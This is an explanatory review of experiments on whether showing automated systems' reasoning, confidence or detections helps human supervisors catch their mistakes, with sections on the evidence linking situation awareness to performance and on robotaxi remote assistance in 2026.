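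The advice was wrong in a quarter of the missions, because the program had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to each factor. For the other half, it also showed graphs of the program's calculations. If the program had left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

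The table gives the results for the 64 students who did not see how confident the program was. The other 67 showed much the same pattern.

| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |

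The graphs led these students to make the right choice about five more times in each set of 100 missions, almost entirely because they accepted correct advice more often. They still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in each set, even though the graphs contained the evidence against them.

The lower workload and faster decisions, usually benefits, may help explain why the students caught no more mistakes. To check the program's work, they would have had to compare each graph with the map, which takes longer than using the graphs only to follow the program's reasoning. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise suggest that people do not always process such displays well enough to validate the advice.

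The less transparent advice may not have been much use. This group chose the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time in practice missions with no advice, and about 82 per cent of the time overall with the less transparent advice. The comparison is loose because the practice missions may have been easier, but the graphs may partly have made up for advice that helped little.

Similar experiments have found similar or worse results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), more transparency raised the acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 94 per cent but did not reliably change how much wrong advice people rejected overall. People using the more transparent display also caught a smaller share of mistakes when the automation was more reliable. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, but the finding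 fits what the NTSB says about complacency. In a 2021 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and less able overall to tell it from correct advice.

Supervisors at work may well catch fewer mistakes than these students did. The students knew that the program was often wrong, had nothing else to do, and learned after every mission whether its advice had been right. A supervisor whose drone is wrong once a month has much less reason to check its graphs.

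### Does it help to show how confident the machine is?

A machine could flag low-confidence decisions for the supervisor to check. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by telling half of the students whether the program was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" in each recommendation. They explained that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confident, and the labels were accurate.

| Label | Correct recommendations per 100 missions | Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
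|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 93% | 67% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 89% | 75% |

The percentages are for the more transparent display. The students clearly paid attention to the labels, because they accepted more advice of both kinds when the program was highly confident. The labels changed the students' bias, but their sensitivity was practically the same for both labels. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not.

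This is partly because the program was right more often than wrong even when it was only somewhat confident. A student who rejected all 50 of these recommendations would have caught 20 mistakes but also rejected 30 correct choices. To do better, students had to take the label as a reason to examine the graphs, and there is no sign that they did. The graphs helped students who saw labels no more than they helped those who did not.

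Confidence displays can work when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used a decision aid for ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Those who saw how the aid's confidence changed were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was correct only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule. Many pilots reported always rejecting it, which meant they also did so when it was correct.

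A more basic problem is that, for confidence labels to help, the software has to recognise when it might be wrong. The students caught only about three of the five mistakes labelled "highly confident". This figure is rough because there were so few such mistakes, but confidence labels make mistakes of this kind harder to catch.

### A reason that people could check

The best evidence that an explanation can help people catch mistakes comes from a US Army convoy experiment, in which a program called RoboLeader recommended detours around hazards such as dense fog. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised three vehicles with RoboLeader's help while also watching camera images for threats and answering questions from their commander.

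Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, six of them unnecessary. Each person received the recommendation alone, the recommendation with its reason, or the recommendation with its reason and the age of the information. The researchers then ran a second experiment with another 60 people, whose maps showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original route.

| Message | First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | First experiment: correct suggestions rejected (of 12) | Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Second experiment: correct suggestions rejected (of 12) |
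|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, people who received no reason accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, and six of those 20 people accepted every one. People who received the reason accepted fewer than one in five. They rejected hardly any more of the correct suggestions, so the reason did not simply make them more suspicious of every suggestion. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones, of 1.4 without the reason and 2.2 with it.

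The reason probably helped because people could check it against the commander's messages, which stated whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Someone who read that RoboLeader recommended a change to avoid fog could remember that the fog had lifted, but someone who read only "Change to convoy path recommended" had to work out which hazard had prompted the message before looking for evidence against it. Wright and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also account for the difference from the vehicle experiment. In that experiment, people had to look for an omission in three graphs, and they were already catching 72 per cent of mistakes without the graphs.

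Adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. Nobody had told the participants how to use it, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led people to defer to the program. People trusted RoboLeader least when they received the reason alone, which was the best message, so trust ratings would have been a bad guide to choosing one. Only the difference in trust between that message and the longest one was statistically reliable.

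In the second experiment, giving the reason made no reliable difference. People who received only the recommendation now accepted one wrong suggestion on average. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even without reasons. But these people rejected nearly four correct suggestions, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment. By the same rough calculation, their sensitivity barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.5, while their bias moved from −0.8 to 0.2. The fuller map seems to have made people more sceptical of RoboLeader without making them much better at judging when it was wrong. Their average score for all 18 decisions was 13.2, slightly lower than the 14.1 in the first experiment.

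That result might be acceptable if following a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one, for example if an unnecessary detour could lead the convoy into an ambush. But people did not get better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and counting only the mistakes they accepted would have made it look as if they had.

### When the machine detects nothing

None of this helps with a silent failure, in which the machine misses a hazard and carries on without warning. *From Awareness to Intent*, a 2026 driving study by Wang, Yan and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which people coped badly with such failures. In one, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly after their car silently stopped keeping its lane. In another, drivers braked later than they did when driving manually.

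A car could help its driver notice what it has missed by continuously showing what it has detected. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this on 48 drivers in a simulator. On the windscreen, one group saw boxes around the road users and objects that the car had detected, a second saw a green line along the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six situations in which the car failed without warning, such as not detecting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. The only clues in the display were that the pedestrian had no box or that the green line ran straight through them.

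Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher on average than those who saw neither boxes nor the green line. The scale went up to 7, and the average rating was 5.2. Drivers who saw both boxes and line rated their awareness lower than those who saw only boxes, perhaps because the windscreen was cluttered. The line increased trust with or without boxes, which is worrying because drivers gave these ratings after failures in which the line could lead them into a pedestrian.

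It is less clear whether the displays prevented crashes. Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 failures analysed, but no display had a reliable direct effect on success. In a statistical model, the displays did have an indirect effect: they raised awareness, and higher awareness went with more successful takeovers. Wang, Yan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that such displays help mainly by raising awareness.

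The main problem with this interpretation is that drivers rated their awareness with SART after each failure, so success may have raised their ratings. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect these ratings. They also give no results for unnecessary takeovers, so drivers with a display may have become quicker to take over without becoming better at recognising failures.

The study is also inconsistent about night driving. Its discussion describes drivers as more aware at night and attributes this to extra vigilance, but its results show lower awareness and fewer successful takeovers at night.

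Every driver had practised with a silent failure and then encountered one about every five minutes, so they knew what to look for. A missing box would be harder to notice after a month in which the car had detected everything. On the moor, the supervisor would also have to see the walker before she could notice that the software had not drawn a box.

### Evidence, prompts and a second look

Raw evidence, such as a camera frame, is the most direct way to help people catch a false report. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the machine's answer was easier than doing the whole task alone. This fits the convoy experiment, where people could check a single hazard against a message. It may also explain why most people who saw the drone's live video did not notice that the report of a person was false, since they had to identify a small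 object in a moving picture while other things were happening.

A clear, enlarged frame might have helped participants notice the mistake, but the drone study gives no evidence that it would. In the video that included camera frames, the frames showed the real person, while the false report was about mist. A supervisor needs evidence about the particular claim that might be wrong, ideally from a source other than the software that made it.

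Another remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This is awkward on the loop, because the drone has usually acted before the supervisor hears about it. It could still work for a sighting if the display showed the picture without a label, asked "What is this?", and only then revealed that the software had detected a person. She would have to answer for true sightings as well as false ones, so the question is worth the interruption mainly before a major step such as sending a rescue team up the hill. None of these experiments tested deciding first with people supervising several machines.

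Designers can help people correct the machine's mistakes by making it easier to reject its suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a supervisor can accept a sighting with one click but has to open a menu and type a reason to reject it, she will probably accept more false sightings, so rejecting one should also take one click.

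Drawing boxes around everything the software has detected is worth testing further as a way to catch silent failures, but it depends on a person noticing that a box is missing. If drone 3 has flown over the walker without detecting them, a second pass by a drone with a heat-sensing camera is probably a better safeguard than any explanation from drone 3.

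## Does better awareness make people better supervisors at work?

People with better awareness perform better on average. A supervisor who knows that mist is drifting towards drone 4, for example, has a better chance of keeping the drone off the power line. But the link is weak and differs greatly from one study to the next. Researchers rely on it whenever they test a display by measuring awareness alone and take a higher score as a sign that people will supervise better. Trained navigators and plant operators have also benefited from seeing more of what a machine is doing, though not with every kind of automation, and the navigators needed more time.

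### How strong is the link?

In *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers that measured both people's situation awareness and how well they did a task. The average correlation between the two was 0.26.

The correlation between awareness and performance is 0.26. Squaring it gives the share of variance it accounts for, so differences in awareness account for about 7 per cent of the variance in performance. Other factors, such as skill, luck and measurement error, account for the rest.

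It may be easier to picture 100 supervisors who take an awareness test and then run a search. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of the more aware half who also end up in the better-performing half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The table applies this to the figures from Bakdash and colleagues and to a higher estimate by Endsley.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variance accounted for | Of the 50 most aware supervisors, how many perform in the better half |
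|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bottom of the plausible range | 2% | 23 |
| 0 | No relationship | 0% | 25 |
| 0.26 | Average in Bakdash and colleagues | 7% | 29 |
| 0.46 | Average in Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis | 21% | 33 |
| 0.60 | Top of the plausible range | 36% | 35 |

Choosing supervisors by their awareness scores would therefore beat tossing a coin, but not by much.

The range from −0.15 to 0.60 shows where the result for a particular task and measure might plausibly fall, not how uncertain the average is. Most of the range is positive, but it includes cases where awareness makes no difference or where more aware people do slightly worse. They could do worse if awareness takes time to acquire. A supervisor who reads every status panel would score well on a test of the drones' heights but might spot the walker later than a colleague who watched only the video.

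The correlation of 0.26 may understate how much awareness matters. Unreliable tests weaken a correlation. If the awareness and performance tests each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect, a true correlation of 0.43 would show up as 0.26. Many performance measures also cover a whole session, and an autonomous system needs no help for most of it. Awareness may hardly matter during that time but matter a great deal in the ten seconds after a motor fails.

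A correlation does not show that awareness causes good performance. Experienced people may be better at both. Even if the whole correlation of 0.26 were causal, a better display would have a small effect on performance. Suppose an explanation raised awareness by half a standard deviation, a respectable gain. Performance would rise by 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average supervisor from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. An experiment would need roughly 930 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. Most studies of explanations have a few dozen people, so they could easily find a gain in awareness and no gain in performance even if both gains were real.

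Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and suggest that the main theories of situation awareness may need revising. Endsley's theory does not obviously require a strong correlation between the two, since it holds only that awareness makes good performance more likely. But the theory is hard to test if any positive correlation would be consistent with it.

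### Which results should count?

Endsley's own synthesis was much more favourable. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, describe it as a detailed meta-analysis of 243 studies. Objective measures of awareness, such as SAGAT, predicted performance in 89 per cent of the studies that used them, with an average correlation of 0.46.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to how Endsley calculated these figures. Most of the papers reported several correlations between awareness and performance. Endsley gave a paper full marks for showing that awareness predicts performance if at least one correlation was positive and statistically significant, half marks if the best one was nearly significant, and zero otherwise. She then averaged only the significant and nearly significant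 correlations to estimate the strength of the link.

The scoring rule is generous because a paper with several correlations gets several chances. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, each test would have about a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three independent tests would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

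With a modest correlation, almost four papers in five would get full marks, even though most individual tests would fail. If near misses also count, about nine in ten would get at least some marks, which is close to Endsley's 89 per cent. Her figure is still evidence of some link, because without one only about 14 per cent of such papers would get full marks, unless journals had rejected most of the papers that fell short.

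Leaving out the weaker correlations affects the average more directly. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.34 to be significant by the test Endsley used, or about 0.27 to be nearly significant. Smaller correlations are left out, so the average has to be fairly high whatever the true correlation is.

Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of her 46 papers and included every correlation reported in enough detail. Of these 241 correlations, 124 were not statistically significant. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

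Even 0.29 may be too high. The same papers left out another 139 results or described them only as not significant, so Bakdash and colleagues could not include them. Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, which makes results look more certain than they are. Bakdash and colleagues acknowledge that they reanalysed Endsley's selection of papers and did not search for others. Their later meta-analysis, which did include a systematic search, found an average of 0.26.

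Endsley defended her method by pointing out that not all awareness is relevant to all performance, and that most studies measure only a few kinds of performance. Knowing drone 4's height, for example, should help a supervisor keep it clear of the power line, but there is no reason it should help her recognise a walker in the heather. Averaging the two correlations would understate how much knowing the height helps. But researchers can decide which kinds of awareness and performance should be related before they see the results. Endsley instead used statistical significance to decide which pairs were relevant, so she would have dropped a relevant pair that failed to correlate.

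Endsley and Sasangohar briefly repeat her argument in a wider defence of their profession. They say that Bakdash and colleagues ignored how particular aspects of awareness logically relate to particular aspects of performance, and they restate the figures of 89 per cent and 0.46. They do not answer the objection about selecting significant results, and Bakdash and colleagues are right on that point. Endsley's argument is more useful for explaining why the correlations vary so much.

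A newer synthesis is closer to the lower estimates. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. By convention, a correlation of about 0.3 is moderate and one of 0.5 is large. Only some of their 265 results concern performance, because they also studied seven factors that may affect awareness. Of these, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. They examined six conditions that might explain why findings about these factors differ, but did not do the same for the link between awareness and performance, so it is still mostly unexplained when awareness improves performance.

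The relationship between awareness and performance may not be linear, although an ordinary correlation assumes it is. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved relationship between the two in teams. On the moor, learning that there is a power line could save a drone, while learning its exact height might add nothing. Averaging over both kinds of knowledge would hide this difference.

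### Ship's navigators understood more but took longer

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from studies of students and online volunteers. Professionals might need explanations less, because they can work out the reasoning themselves, or they might use them better, because they know what to check.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 navigators on a system that steers a ship by itself to avoid collisions and groundings. They created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it used. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe had first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what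 information they need, then developed the display in workshops with five.

The navigators had better awareness with the more transparent displays and reported no higher workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness and raised their workload whichever display they used, except that more transparency cancelled out its effect on comprehension, Endsley's second level of awareness. This is valuable because supervisors are most likely to need help when many ships are around.

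Transparency worsened the navigators' performance, as they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with such displays where time is short. A ship's officer may have several minutes before a manoeuvre, but the supervisor of a drone descending towards a power line has less time.

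Part of the gain in comprehension is unsurprising, because navigators could hardly have understood reasoning that the display did not show. The gain still matters for supervisors, who have no other way to see that reasoning. A more serious limitation is that the navigators only had to interpret the system's decisions, not take over from it. The experiment shows that trained people can take in a fuller explanation without feeling overloaded, but it did not test whether they would stop a bad manoeuvre more often. The convoy and vehicle experiments suggest that this depends on whether the explanation includes something they can check.

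*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a related study. Adding layers of information did not improve awareness at every level, though participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. Participants also tended to become passive in their decisions, which is worrying because a supervisor who understands the system's plan but has stopped considering alternatives will still do well on an awareness test. This passivity isn't inevitable. In the small study with four ship's officers, three turned down a proposed manoeuvre after reading the explanation for it.

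### Plant operators and automation that takes charge

Nuclear plant operators are highly trained supervisors, and researchers can test them in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the behaviour of an entire plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three such studies with licensed crews. In the first two, crews benefited from displays that showed what individual automatic devices were doing, such as devices that regulate a temperature or block a dangerous action.

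The benefits did not recur in the third study, in which automation with its own displays carried out the plant's operating procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from small automatic devices to software that acts as an agent. This is a problem for anyone designing explanations for drones or cars, which are much closer to the software in the third study.

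The third study changed both the automation and how the display presented it, so it does not prove that transparency fails with agents. The navigators' collision-avoidance system was also an agent, and transparency improved the navigators' awareness. But they were looking at one system's plan for one ship, while the crews also had a plant to watch. A drone supervisor with four aircraft and a map is probably more like the crews.

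The same two researchers have also questioned whether losing awareness harms performance in the way theory predicts. Their opponents call the prediction the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues say that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but that performance suffers more when it fails because people have lost situation awareness.

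In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked again at four older plant studies and did not find this pattern. In one from 2002, automating the procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or how well people coped with failures. In another, from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators had probably been out of the loop and 127 in which they had not. After plant experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected harm to performance was absent.

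The 2002 result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning list several possible explanations for it: the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and nobody required them to use the automated procedures. Judging by its statistics, the experiment was also very small. Wickens and colleagues dispute the claim that data from these simulators overturn a pattern found in a meta-analysis.

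Neither side's evidence settles what happens in a real control room, but the effect might plausibly be smaller there because a plant has alarms, written procedures and several people watching. If one operator loses track, another may notice. The person at the drone desk has fewer of these protections, so her awareness may matter more to the outcome than a plant operator's does.

### Helping a stopped vehicle from a distance

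In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, then stops and requests advice from a person, who does not have to watch it continuously. German law allows this on public roads only if the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state without help, so that the person's answer is never urgent. The person must also have a suitable technical qualification.

A remote assistant normally knows nothing about the scene when a request arrives, and has to build up awareness from cameras and a map. She cannot feel the road or look over her shoulder, and the camera feed reaches her with a delay.

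*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a desk built for this job at the German Aerospace Center, with seven screens for camera views, requests, the vehicle's condition and maps. When a simulated shuttle bus needed help, the display showed the problem and a suggested response, such as "Give Clearance". In one scenario, the bus had stopped at a puddle because its software misinterpreted reflections of the surrounding buildings. In the others, a parked vehicle blocked the lane or a closed road required a new route.

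The researchers analysed results from 34 engineers aged 23 to 31 who met the legal requirements for the job but did not do it for a living. To imitate the load of other duties, the researchers sometimes read out a series of digits. Participants had to say whether each digit matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. The table gives averages over the three scenarios.

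| Extra task | Time to accept the request | Time to resolve it | Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | Workload (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 seconds | 43.5 seconds | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Match the previous digit | 6.2 seconds | 40.6 seconds | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Match the digit before that | 6.1 seconds | 47.4 seconds | 6.0 | 10.3 |

With the harder digit task, people felt less aware and more mentally loaded. They took about four seconds longer to resolve a request than with no extra task, but this difference could be due to chance. Schrank and colleagues state that people took longer as their load increased, but people were fastest with the easier digit task. Practice may explain this, because everyone did the scenarios without digits first.

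The researchers conclude that the desk gave people sufficient situation awareness even under load because the ratings stayed above the middle of the scale, which is not a safety standard. The ratings came from SART, whose scores fall when a task feels more demanding, even if people know just as much. Nobody asked the participants factual questions about the scene. The puddle was also harmless every time, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have refused clearance if a child's toy had been in the water or a child had been beside the puddle.

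The study is more convincing on workload. The requests were simple and well rehearsed, yet a modest extra task raised workload by more than half. Schrank and colleagues suggest having someone else do jobs such as talking to passengers, and adding to remote assistants' duties gradually while monitoring the effect on safety. They did not compare their desk with another, so it is unclear how much the suggested responses or the layout contributed.

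### Remote staff for robotaxis in 2026

Robotaxi companies now employ people to do this work. On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often people intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long the connection to the vehicle takes. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the findings on 31 March and reported that safety practices varied significantly across the industry. He then urged federal safety officials to investigate. Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that some of the remote staff work outside the United States, and that Markey sees risks to safety, national security and privacy.

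The companies differ in what they have their remote staff do. Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company said they had never done so on the road in normal service. Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 mph, techyes reported in *Robotaxi remote assistance Markey investigation Waymo Tesla* (2026). The company called this a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it.

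Advising a stationary car and piloting a moving one require different awareness. An adviser can study the picture before answering, but someone piloting the car needs to know what is around it now, and the connection makes that harder. If the picture arrived half a second late, a car travelling at 10 mph would already be more than two metres past where it appeared to be, compared with less than half a metre at 2 mph.

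*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Nobody could follow 43 cars the way the supervisor on the moor follows four drones. The arrangement can work only if the cars rarely need help and can detect when they do. A car that fails to detect a hazard will not request help with it, and unlike the test car in Tempe, it has no one in the driver's seat who might look up and see the hazard. For this reason, Senator Markey's report argues that driverless vehicles need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than vehicles with a human backup on board.

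Waymo checks its agents' driving records and criminal backgrounds, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. These are sensible hiring requirements, but they do not measure what an agent understands about a scene when a request comes in, or whether the car's report of its problem helps. A company could test both with an existing method by replaying recorded requests to its agents in a simulator, varying what the car reports, and asking SAGAT questions before the agents respond to each request.

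The number of vehicles per agent is also a poor measure of workload, because workload depends on how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. If each request took 50 seconds, roughly as long as in the German experiment, an agent who received one request per ride would be busy for about 28 minutes of every hour, and for much longer at peak times. With one request in ten rides, she would be busy for less than three minutes an hour and would spend the rest waiting. The busier agent might need shorter explanations and more colleagues, while the other would have more trouble staying alert. Markey criticised companies for refusing to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, and without that number outsiders cannot tell which of these problems the agents have.
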